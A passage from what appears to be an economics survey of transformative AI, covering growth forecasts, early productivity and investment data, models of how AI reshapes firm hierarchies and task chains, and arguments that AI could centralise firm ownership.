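| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% | 6 years |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.2% | 6 years |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 14.4% | 6 years |

(Korinek and colleagues measure G in logs, so 0.80 means that the cost falls by 55 percent.)

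The disagreement between Acemoglu and his critics comes from several inputs combined. Aghion and Bunel's exposed share is 3 times Acemoglu's, their share of use 2.2 times, their cost saving 1.5 times and their labour share 1.07 times, which multiply to about 10. If Acemoglu kept his other numbers but accepted that AI could affect 60 percent of work, his estimate would still be only 2 percent.

Estimates go out of date quickly because E and G depend on what AI can do, and an estimate made in 2024 had to rely on evidence about much weaker systems. D depends on firms and may change more slowly. The formula leaves out new products, faster research and the extra capital that automation attracts, so it gives only part of the effect on GDP. It is also an approximation that works best for small savings. The formula's gain grows without limit as G does, whereas Jones and Tonetti's weak links cap the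 gain.

### When investment determines the pace of automation

In all these calculations, economists choose how much work AI will do. In Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) simulation, automation instead results from investment. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes GATE as an integrated assessment model, a type climate economists use to connect the economy with the climate.

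In GATE, as in the model of Davidson and co-authors, higher output pays for more compute. But in GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do also rises with effective compute, which results from investment in both chips and better algorithms.

Investment strongly affects how quickly AI automates tasks. Suppose, for example, that every tenfold rise in effective compute automated another tenth of all tasks. If the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency tripled each year, as in the estimates given earlier, effective compute would grow 7.8-fold a year and AI would automate another tenth of tasks every 13 months. If weaker investment cut those rates to 1.3-fold and 1.5-fold, automating another tenth would take three and a half years.

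Potlogea and Ho report that growth surges more easily in GATE than they expected and that the model supports much larger investment in AI. According to the blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI*, GATE can produce growth of about 30 percent a year. But the result depends on how much compute it takes to automate each further task, and no historical data cover the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

Investment is also good evidence of what firms expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, asked how productive AI would have to become for current spending to break even. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, they found that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise by 170 percent, which would make GDP 5 percentage points higher by 2030. Their most optimistic case, a gain of 58 points, requires two further productivity booms in 2029 and 2030, each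 with a 50 percent chance. The five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on capital in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter put the figure for 2027 at $1.09 trillion. However, companies racing for a dominant position may spend too much, in which case the calculation overstates the boom.

Automation may depend on data as well as compute. Windfall Trust also describes a model by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia in which AI learns a task from the data that people generate while doing it. When tasks are essential, people concentrate on the ones AI cannot do. That protects their wages for a time, but it also produces the data AI needs to take over those tasks, so people's work on the weak links could lead to their automation. The model assumes that ordinary work leaves usable data behind, but companies sell specially made training data, which suggests that it often does not.

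### The case for 4 to 5 percent

To support their baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth, Moll and Imas advise people to think about how rich a country will be before thinking about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. An economy growing by 16.6 percent a year would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Growth also takes time to speed up. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year for the first five years would need to grow by 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double in 15 years.

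This exercise corrects careless use of growth rates, but it relies on people's sense of what is plausible, which past experience may have made unreliable. An English farmer in 1700, for example, would have found modern incomes absurd. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, notes that British growth per person rose about fifteenfold, from 0.07 percent a year before 1652 to about 1 percent by 1850. But Clancy thinks the comparison with today is misleading, because single years with ten times the average growth were fairly common at the start of the Industrial Revolution and are much rarer now. An acceleration of the same size relative to normal yearly variation would raise growth in rich countries today only to about 2.8 percent. It is unclear why yearly variation is the right measure, though, since bad harvests and wars caused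 much of it in the past.

Moll and Imas also list five assumptions that they say must all hold for double-digit growth. Earlier sections discussed two of them, fast automation across the whole economy and enough buyers for its output. The others are that people keep spending heavily on what machines make, that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value, and that automated research makes technology improve explosively. The last is doubtful even if AI can do all the research. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an argument by Philip Trammell that millions of virtual researchers may be slowed by the difficulty of dividing their work and combining the results.

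Listing the five assumptions separately can make fast growth look less likely than it is, because they are closely related. AI good enough to automate research would probably also automate other work faster, so all five are more likely to hold together than if they were independent. With independence, an 80 percent chance for each would give only about a one-in-three chance for all five. Explosive research is also not strictly necessary, since output in the all-machine economy described earlier grows by 10 percent a year without any new ideas. The case against double-digit growth by 2040 therefore depends mostly on the speed of automation, especially of physical work.

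Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a similar view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that their pace will determine how soon the economic effects arrive.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the bet mentioned earlier. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its highest level up to a year earlier. At those odds, their side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of winning above 20 percent, so they don't have to think explosive growth is likely. In the extreme scenario, they would win by about the start of 2030.

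Moll and Imas are optimistic compared with other economists. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey of economists and AI experts who expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050, even if AI capabilities improved extremely fast before 2030.

### The data to late 2026

AI has clearly raised investment. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, reports that Americans spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them. By the third quarter of 2026 this spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. But about 1 percentage point of that paid for imported equipment, which does not count towards US GDP.

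Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman estimates that the building boom has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. The total is 0.6 percent when the estimate includes the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes households spend more. The building boom has also displaced some other investment, because the economy was already near full employment and extra demand pushes up interest rates. If the building and stock market booms both ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

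These estimates measure spending on building AI, not the work AI does. Furman deliberately leaves out any productivity gains, and describes the signs of them so far as "debatable and not large". GDP growth shows no sign of accelerating. According to *木头姐预言AI推理Token用量增长25倍或使美国GDP达两位数增长* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, US output grew at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The investor Cathie Wood responded that AI use had grown 25-fold in a year and could soon push growth into double digits.

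But growth in use is a poor guide to growth in output. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 13 each year since 2023. If the price of using AI fell at that rate, a 25-fold rise in use over a year would less than double what customers spend on it. Much of the new use may also go to tasks that were not worth doing at the old price.

Surveys show that AI use is widespread but still limited. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau figures showing that 18 percent of US firms used AI in late 2025, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached a quarter. In an Epoch AI survey, one in five workers said that AI now did work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. But most firms that use AI apply it to few tasks. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for only 10 percent of the work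 it could affect, and that it could affect 14 percent of all paid work. On these assumptions, AI did or assisted with about 1.4 percent of paid work.

Under the shared formula, with cost savings of 0.30 to 0.45 per task, AI would have raised productivity by only 0.25 to 0.38 percent in total by mid-2026. Official statistics could easily miss an effect of that size. Epoch AI estimates that these statistics have understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States.

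Weak productivity data therefore cannot yet rule out any of the three scenarios, which all start from the same readings for 2026. The next table applies the formula to the paths that Korinek and colleagues assume and shows how many percentage points AI would add to productivity growth.

| Year | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 2028 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

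Without AI, productivity in the model grows by 1 percent a year. The extreme scenario would nearly triple that rate in 2027, which should be visible unless a recession or financial crisis obscured it. The modest and substantial scenarios differ by less than half a percentage point in 2027, well within normal year-to-year variation. More detailed data on how many tasks firms give to AI, and how much time it saves them, could distinguish those two scenarios sooner than GDP data could.

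## How work inside firms would be reorganised

How much time AI saves depends partly on how a firm divides its work. If staff can ask an AI model questions they used to take to a senior colleague, the firm may need fewer senior staff, or each may be able to supervise more people. In growth models, such changes are part of total factor productivity (TFP). Models of organisation are meant to explain them, and start from the fact that experts have limited time.

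### The knowledge hierarchy

Luis Garicano explained in 2000 why firms arrange people in layers. Much expertise is hard to write down, so using it takes the expert's time. Firms save that time by having less knowledgeable workers try every problem first and pass on only the ones they cannot solve. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described the result in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

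Suppose each worker takes on one problem a day and solves 60 percent of them, and each request for help takes half a day of an expert's time. A worker then uses 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the expert's day, so one expert can serve five workers. If workers solve 80 percent of problems, the expert can serve ten. In general, the expert's span of control is

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

where z is the share of problems that workers solve themselves and h is the time each request takes. If the expert can solve everything, a team of five workers and one expert solves five problems a day. The same six people working separately would solve four.

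Technology can widen the span by raising z, through better access to knowledge, or by lowering h, through easier communication. The first lets workers decide more for themselves, while the second encourages them to ask for help. Consistent with this, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors found in 2014 that workers had more autonomy in firms that used information systems such as design software, and less in firms that used communication systems such as intranets. AI can improve both access to knowledge and communication, so the theory alone does not settle whether it would decentralise decisions.

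### AI agents as workers and experts

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI agents to this hierarchy. All the agents have the same knowledge, and there is plenty of compute to run them. The effects depend on how much the agents know and whether they are autonomous (able to take on problems themselves) or can only advise people.

A small example shows why. Novices solve half of all problems, experts solve all of them, and an expert still needs half a day to help with each problem a novice can't solve. One expert can therefore serve four novices, and together they solve four problems a day. If each novice earns the equivalent of 0.55 solved problems a day, 1.8 is left for the expert.

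| | Novice's daily pay | Expert's daily pay |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 50% of problems | 0.5 | 2 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 80% | 0.6 | 2 |
| AI that solves 80% but can only advise | 0.8 | 1 |

Hiring an autonomous agent costs as much as the agent could produce alone, because its owner could always put it to work alone. An agent that solves half of all problems therefore costs 0.5 a day. The expert can supervise four of them, produce 4 a day, pay 2 for the agents and keep 2, so novices can no longer ask for more than 0.5.

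An AI agent that solves 80 percent of problems costs 0.8 a day. The expert can supervise ten agents, whose output is worth 10 with the expert's help, and keep 2 after paying 8 for them. Novices also gain, because they can now get help from AI. Each novice needs a quarter of an agent's day, which costs 0.2, and solves 0.8 problems with that help, so the novice keeps 0.6.

If AI can only advise, spare compute has no other use and its price falls to zero, so novices keep all of the 0.8. The expert has no AI workers to supervise and would have to pay human workers at least 0.8 each, so the expert earns more by working alone.

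Ide and Talamàs prove that the same pattern holds in a whole economy where people's knowledge varies continuously. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, and AI that only advises mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. But autonomous AI produces more. In the example, with 11 units of compute for each group of one expert and four novices, output is 13.2 problems a day if the better AI is autonomous and 4.2 if it can only advise. Of the 13.2, 8.8 goes to the owners of the compute, so restricting AI to advising would reduce workers' income much less than it would reduce total output.

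The experts' advantage also depends on their being able to solve problems that AI can't. If AI solved 99 percent of problems, an expert could supervise 200 agents and would still earn 2. If it solved all of them, the expert would have nothing to add and would earn 1, while a novice with AI help would earn 0.75. Transformative AI would be close to solving all problems, so large gains for experts may be temporary.

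An earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024), also shows how autonomous AI changes firms.

| | AI as knowledgeable as today's workers | AI as knowledgeable as today's experts |
|---|---|---|
| People move | From routine work to solving hard problems | From solving hard problems to routine work |
| Firms become | Smaller, less productive, less decentralised | Larger, more productive, more decentralised |
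| Least knowledgeable people | Lose | Gain |
| Most knowledgeable people | Gain | Gain |

AI that can do workers' jobs could make firms less productive. The best experts switch to supervising AI, and the best workers replace them as experts for everyone else. The people left in routine work know less, and so do the experts who help them. If these workers can solve 50 percent of problems instead of 70 percent, the number a supervisor can serve drops from 6.7 to four. Total output still rises because the AI produces too. When AI can do the experts' jobs, the weaker experts return to routine work, where they rarely need help, so each supervisor can serve more workers.

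The distinction between AI that advises and AI that works alone could explain a conflict in the evidence. In experiments, AI assistants have mostly helped less skilled workers catch up, but data on firms suggest that AI complements skilled staff and replaces less skilled ones. Ide and Talamàs match the experiments to AI that advises and the firm data to basic autonomous AI. This explanation is plausible, but it is not a strong test of their model, because both sets of findings predate it. If the explanation is right, experiments with chat assistants are a poor guide to the effects of agents like those that now write most of Anthropic's code.

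### How far spans of control can widen

Ide and Talamàs keep h, the cost of asking for help, fixed. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, instead lets AI reduce the time a manager spends on each worker. AI can collect progress reports and schedule work, but some decisions still need a person. In a newsroom, AI can draft routine briefs, but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story. The share of a manager's time that each worker takes is

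c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

where c₀ is the share without AI, K is the amount of AI that helps with coordination, γ is how effective it is, and f is the part that AI cannot remove. The span of control is 1/c. As K grows, c falls towards f and the span rises towards 1/f.

The table uses the values from Farach's illustration, with c₀ at 0.3, f at 0.06 and γ at 1. It also shows how many layers a firm with 1,000 workers needs.

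| AI for coordination (K) | Span if f = 0.06 | Layers | Span if f = 0 | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 6 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5 | 6.7 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 3 | 37 | 2 |
| 100 | 16 | 3 | 337 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 16.7 | 3 | Unlimited | 1 |

When f is 0.06, the number of managers falls from about 430 to 64, and most of the reduction comes early. The decisions that still need a person are a weak link inside the firm.

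The limit also affects managers' pay. In Farach's model, better managers may benefit from AI sooner, which widens pay gaps for a time. If f is the same for everyone, those gaps eventually close. But a manager who needs half as much time per worker for these decisions as another eventually supervises twice as many people and earns about 1.6 times as much.

Farach, who works at Microsoft, assumes the value of f rather than estimating it. The supporting evidence is indirect. In a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, AI models chose correctly between courses of action 62 percent of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21 percent when it would emerge only after much further work. The benchmark measures the judgement of current models, so it does not show that f is permanent. Firms can also avoid some decisions by having AI try every option and keeping the best result,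 which is cheap for software but not for a factory.

Cost may also keep AI from flattening a firm. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, count the risk of errors, legal breaches and damage to a firm's reputation as part of the cost of using AI. In their model, a firm removes a layer of management if doing so doesn't raise total cost. This condition comes close to assuming the result, but it shows why an AI manager that is cheap to run could still raise a firm's total cost.

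### Evidence on flatter firms

Companies rarely publish their organisation charts, so Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, reconstructed the layers of more than 3,100 US public companies from online résumés covering 2016 to 2023. If people in one job often move to another within the firm but seldom move back, the second job probably ranks higher. They put jobs with many sideways moves between them in the same layer.

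Ewens and Giroud then followed 1,491 companies over time and compared the number of layers with the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, a company had about 6 percent fewer layers, or two thirds of a layer in a company with eleven. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and they describe the test as under-powered because few companies changed their number of layers much.

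The number of layers is also uncertain. The average company has ten in the October 2025 version of the paper but six in a revised version, although Ewens and Giroud still find that companies become flatter after adopting AI. Job advertisements for AI skills mostly identify companies that build AI systems, and the data end before AI agents spread. Companies that hire AI specialists may also be reorganising for other reasons.

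The evidence on older software is stronger. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* covers tools such as Jira and Smartsheet, which teams use to share plans and track tasks. The study followed 3,017 US public companies from 2010 to 2019 and compared changes at those that adopted the tools with changes at those that had not. After adoption, managers' share of employees fell by about 3 percent, for example from 20 to 19.4 percent of staff. Advertisements for non-managerial jobs mentioned skills linked to decentralised work 5 to 7 percent more often.

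This second result helps to explain the first. A firm may need fewer managers because each can supervise more people or because people need less supervision, and only the latter would lead it to look for more independent staff. AI could bring about either change. The effect is small, which is also a reason not to expect coordination software to eliminate management quickly, though these tools could not answer workers' questions or do their work.

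*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares start-ups built around AI with other American start-ups of the same age and industry. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, the AI start-ups have 25 percent fewer staff, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers are each about 15 percent lower. Their hierarchies are flatter by half a seniority level, yet investors value them about as highly. Kim and Koning find that much of the difference comes from what these firms sell. A company whose product is an AI lawyer needs few lawyers, even if it organises its remaining staff in the usual way. The comparison therefore does not show that an ordinary company would shrink this much by adopting AI.

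Company announcements suggest faster change. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) lists Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey among companies that are cutting management layers, merging departments or using AI agents for routine work. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consultancy Korn Ferry, in which 41 percent said their company had trimmed management layers in the past year. Cloudflare's chief executive cut about a fifth of the workforce and described most of those dismissed as "measurers", a group that includes middle managers and finance staff.

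These reports show that companies are removing managers, but they don't show how much of this is due to AI. Executives also cut management layers to save money, and AI is an attractive explanation for the cuts. Goldman says the trend is far from mainstream. It also raises a problem that the hierarchy models omit. Experts usually learn by doing junior work, so a firm that automates that work may later run short of people who can supervise AI.

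### Automating neighbouring steps together

Flattening changes who reports to whom. AI can also change the order of work and how a firm groups it into jobs. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, propose treating a firm as a network of steps, with arrows from each step to those that depend on it. Speeding up an early step may only lengthen the queue at a later one, so they expect AI to raise output most readily near the end of the process. (Chatterji is OpenAI's chief economist, though the company did not support the work.)

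Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply Kremer's O-ring theory to one worker who does several interdependent tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better. Suppose a worker spends one hour on each of four tasks, the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the product is the four qualities multiplied together, which is 1. If a machine does one task with quality q, the worker can spend 4/3 hours on each of the other three, and the value becomes q × (4/3)³, or about 2.37q. Automation therefore raises the product's value if q is above about 0.42, which is less than half the quality the worker achieved on that task.

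| Task automated | Machine quality needed |
|---|---|
| First | 0.42 |
| Second | 0.59 |
| Third | 1 |
| Fourth | 4 |

The last task is the hardest to automate because the worker now spends all four hours on it. Scoring each task separately would leave out this effect and could overstate how soon AI will replace the whole job.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion by considering the order of steps. When AI does a single step, a person must check the result and AI tries again if the result fails, but when AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one.

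| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check AI once | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm considers each step separately, people do the first two and AI does the third, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 units of time. If AI does all three, it gets everything right only about 26 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.2565). But each attempt takes only 4 units of a person's time, so the expected total is 4/0.2565 = 15.6 units. AI therefore does the second step even though it is bad at it, because stopping for a person to do it would take more time.

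The advantage of chains over separate steps depends heavily on the assumption that checking the last step reveals every earlier mistake without extra work. It would disappear if checking the whole chain took more than about 9 units instead of 4. A wrong figure in a finished report can be much harder to spot than the same figure in a table, so chains should suit work with reliable tests, such as software, better than work that relies on judgement.

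The order of the steps matters as well as their number. Demirer and colleagues consider two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, people do all four steps and the work takes 28 units. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to 24.2. The share of work exposed to AI, a central input in the forecasts of Acemoglu and of Korinek and colleagues, is one half in both cases.

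Chains also make the effects of better AI uneven. In this example, AI must succeed 75 percent of the time to be worth using for one good step alone, but only 61 percent of the time to be worth using for both together. Raising its success rate from 50 to 60 percent therefore doesn't change which steps it does, but raising it to 62 percent moves half the steps to AI at once.

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do with records of how people use Anthropic's models. They took the order of steps from business processes documented by practitioners and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. Steps done by AI are next to each other more often than they would be by chance. When similar steps appear in different workflows, AI is also more likely to do those where it already does the neighbouring steps. This supports the theory, although neighbouring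 steps may share other features that suit AI, such as having all their data in digital form.

Over a longer period, firms can also redraw jobs. A job that covers more steps needs a more skilled and better-paid worker, while splitting the steps between people requires handovers. AI reduces the skill a broad job needs but can also make handovers easier, so the model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) treats this grouping of steps into tasks and jobs as a design decision.

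### The cost of redesign

Redesigning work takes skilled people away from current production. Chatterji and colleagues expect the disruption to be greatest in firms with long chains of dependent steps, which gives new firms a chance to compete. Evidence from American factories fits this view. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that industrial AI reduced productivity and profits at first but raised them later. Unfinished goods piled up as factories changed their processes, and older businesses suffered the largest losses. This pattern, which economists call a J-curve, is another reason why low productivity figures today are weak evidence about AI's eventual effect.

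During this period, a firm also learns how to use AI in its own work. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) uses workers' job descriptions to measure this knowledge and traces firms' early productivity gains to AI-skilled jobs that build it. A competitor can buy the same model immediately but may need years to learn where it helps.

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a field experiment that tested whether firms can learn more quickly how to reorganise production around AI. All 515 fast-growing start-ups in the study had the same access to AI tools and training, but only the treated group learned how other firms had reorganised. The treated firms found 44 percent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much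 revenue as the control group. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5 percent lower, while their demand for labour did not change.

Because the firms had the same tools, the experiment provides unusually direct evidence that not knowing how to reorganise can limit the gains from AI. The revenue figure probably greatly overstates the gain for a typical start-up, since the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. Start-ups also have few established processes to dismantle, whereas a large manufacturer could learn the same lessons and still face years of disruption before its output rose.

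## Brynjolfsson and Hitzig: why AI could make firms larger and more centralised

Knowledge-hierarchy models explain who should solve a problem but don't address who should own the business. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that transformative AI will move ownership and decisions from local managers to headquarters, which would make firms larger and industries more concentrated. Their argument reopens an old debate about whether anyone can direct an economy from the centre.

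### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist economy could not use its resources well, because without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them. In the 1930s and early 1940s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no board could have enough information. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for cargo. This knowledge changes constantly, and statistics lose it because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. He concluded that decisions that depend on it must rest with the "man on the spot".

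That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and users economise on it, although hardly any of them know why the price rose.

Lange later thought that computers had overcome this objection. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

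### Why ownership matters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the property-rights theory of the firm to apply Hayek's argument to firms. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that contracts are incomplete. The owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves out. If a publisher's contract with a printer does not mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one.

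Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant next to a coal mine. If their contract does not limit the ash in the coal, the mine can supply high-ash coal and demand a high price for coal with less ash. An owner who foresees this may build the plant between several mines instead, even though transport then costs more.

Buying the mine would remove the danger, but it would also make the mine's owner an employee who needs permission to try out ideas and may have to share the gains from them. The former owner would then have less reason to look for improvements. A merger therefore strengthens the buyer's incentive to invest and weakens the seller's.

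Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990 to many assets and people. They found that assets worth more together should have one owner, and that an asset should belong to the people who are indispensable to its use. These rules can conflict in a chain of cafés, where coordination favours a single owner but the managers' local knowledge favours separate ones.

### The model of headquarters and cafés

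Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's basic model has two café managers and a headquarters. Either each manager owns a café or headquarters owns both. All three then make investments that no contract can specify, such as a manager's effort to learn what local customers like. Finally they bargain over the profit.

A party's share depends on what it could contribute to every possible group, an average called the Shapley value. For each extra hour of effort, a manager receives

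- a half of what the hour would add without headquarters,
- a sixth of what it would add with headquarters but without the other manager, and
- a third of what it adds when all three work together.

Suppose the hour adds $60 to profit when a manager and headquarters run one café. Coordinating both cafés multiplies this by κ. If κ is 1.8, the hour adds $108. Without headquarters, the manager adds only a fraction, a, of the $60. If a is 0.2, that is $12, and the manager must own the café to earn it. The table shows the manager's reward for the hour.

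| | Manager owns the café | Headquarters owns both cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cannot be transferred | 36 + 10 + 6 = $52 | 36 + 10 + 0 = $46 |
| AI makes knowledge transferable | 36 + 10 + 6 = $52 | 36 + 18 + 0 = $54 |

In the first row, headquarters cannot run a café without the manager who knows it. If one manager leaves, only one café still works and there is nothing to coordinate. Owning both cafés therefore gives headquarters no greater incentive to invest, while each manager loses the $6 that came from being able to operate alone. Local ownership is better no matter how large κ is, which is Hayek's conclusion expressed in terms of property rights.

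In the second row, AI has recorded what the managers know, so headquarters can run either café without its manager. A manager who works with headquarters now shares in the gain from coordinating both cafés, even if the other manager leaves. That raises the middle term from $10 to $18, which more than offsets the lost $6.

In general, headquarters ownership gives managers the stronger incentive when κ/6 is greater than 1/6 + a/2, or

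κ > 1 + 3a

Each party bears the full cost of its effort but receives only part of the gain, so everyone invests too little. Stronger incentives therefore raise total profit. When a is 0.2, κ has to exceed 1.6. If managers can achieve nothing alone, any gain from coordination is enough.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing to meet it does not show that local ownership is better. Once knowledge is transferable, owning both cafés always gives headquarters a stronger incentive to invest. If κ is 1.4, managers invest less under central ownership but headquarters invests more, and the total could rise or fall.

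The model favours headquarters by assuming that the managers cannot work together without it. If they could, and their cooperation also multiplied the value of their effort by κ, the threshold at a = 0.2 would rise from 1.6 to 1.75. This matters because AI could also make it easier for independent businesses to coordinate.

### How much headquarters can handle

Even if all local knowledge were transferable, people at headquarters could not take it all in. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second. They therefore extend the model to N sites, of which headquarters can process only P. If all managers are alike, central ownership is better when

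κ > (N/P) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The middle column of the table applies this condition to ten sites with a at 0.2.

| Sites headquarters can process (P) | Sufficient κ in the published model | Sufficient κ if other sites carry on uncoordinated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 | 2.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

In the published equations, doubling capacity from five sites to ten halves the threshold. But those equations assume that the manager and headquarters could together produce nothing at a site that headquarters owns but cannot process. It seems more realistic that such a site would carry on without coordination. Under that assumption, shown in the last column, the threshold falls only from 1.49 to 1.24. Greater capacity still favours central ownership, but by less than in the published formula.

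The extended model also assumes that coordination multiplies the value of effort by the same factor, κ, regardless of which sites are involved or how many there are. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Two cafés in one town probably gain more from joint decisions than two in different countries.

### What AI changes

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make knowledge transferable in three ways. It can turn paper records into searchable data, learn hard-to-explain skills by observing people at work, and find patterns that nobody knew about, as in fraud detection. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from its sales data.

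AI also raises P. By 2025, models could take in hundreds of pages or more at once and search much larger collections for relevant facts. Coordinating through a centre also takes fewer connections. Ten cafés that deal directly with one another must maintain 45 relationships, but only ten if each deals with headquarters instead.

Whether this is enough depends on κ and a, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate. The model shows how AI could favour central ownership, but not how many businesses are near the threshold.

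### Evidence from retail chains

The clearest example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which introduced a computer system in the 1980s that gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder Debbi Fields said. Walmart began connecting its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991, a system called Retail Link was generating each store's orders automatically, and central managers rather than store managers decided what each store would stock.

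Retailing has also become much more concentrated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of US retail sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

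Almost all of this evidence concerns earlier information technology. The Mrs. Fields and Walmart systems were in use decades before language models, and most of the rise in concentration came before firms used such models widely. The main exception is Anthropic's Project Vend, in which a language model ran a small shop and failed to make a profit.

Concentration is also an imperfect measure of centralisation because it reflects how sales are divided among firms, not who makes decisions within them. A chain can grow by opening more shops while giving their managers more freedom. The retail cases show that better information can move decisions to headquarters, but they don't show that AI will have the same effect across the economy.

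One of the newer examples even suggests the reverse. In slides presenting the chapter, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) quote a founder of the AI company Gamma, where a product manager built an analytics system instead of asking a data team for help. This fits their prediction that firms can do without specialist departments, but it also gave more independence to someone outside the centre. (The slides list OpenAI as well as Harvard as Hitzig's affiliation.)

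### Recent data on AI and concentration

Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, test the link between AI and market concentration directly across almost 90 US industries, measuring adoption by job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more in an industry where the share of AI jobs grew one standard deviation faster. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was only 0.1 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

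In their model, market concentration rises and then falls because adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large firms can spread this cost over more sales, so they adopt first and gain market share. As AI becomes cheaper, smaller firms adopt it too and regain some of that share. In the model, concentration starts to fall once about 15 percent of firms use AI. US adoption has already passed that level, so concentration should now be falling.

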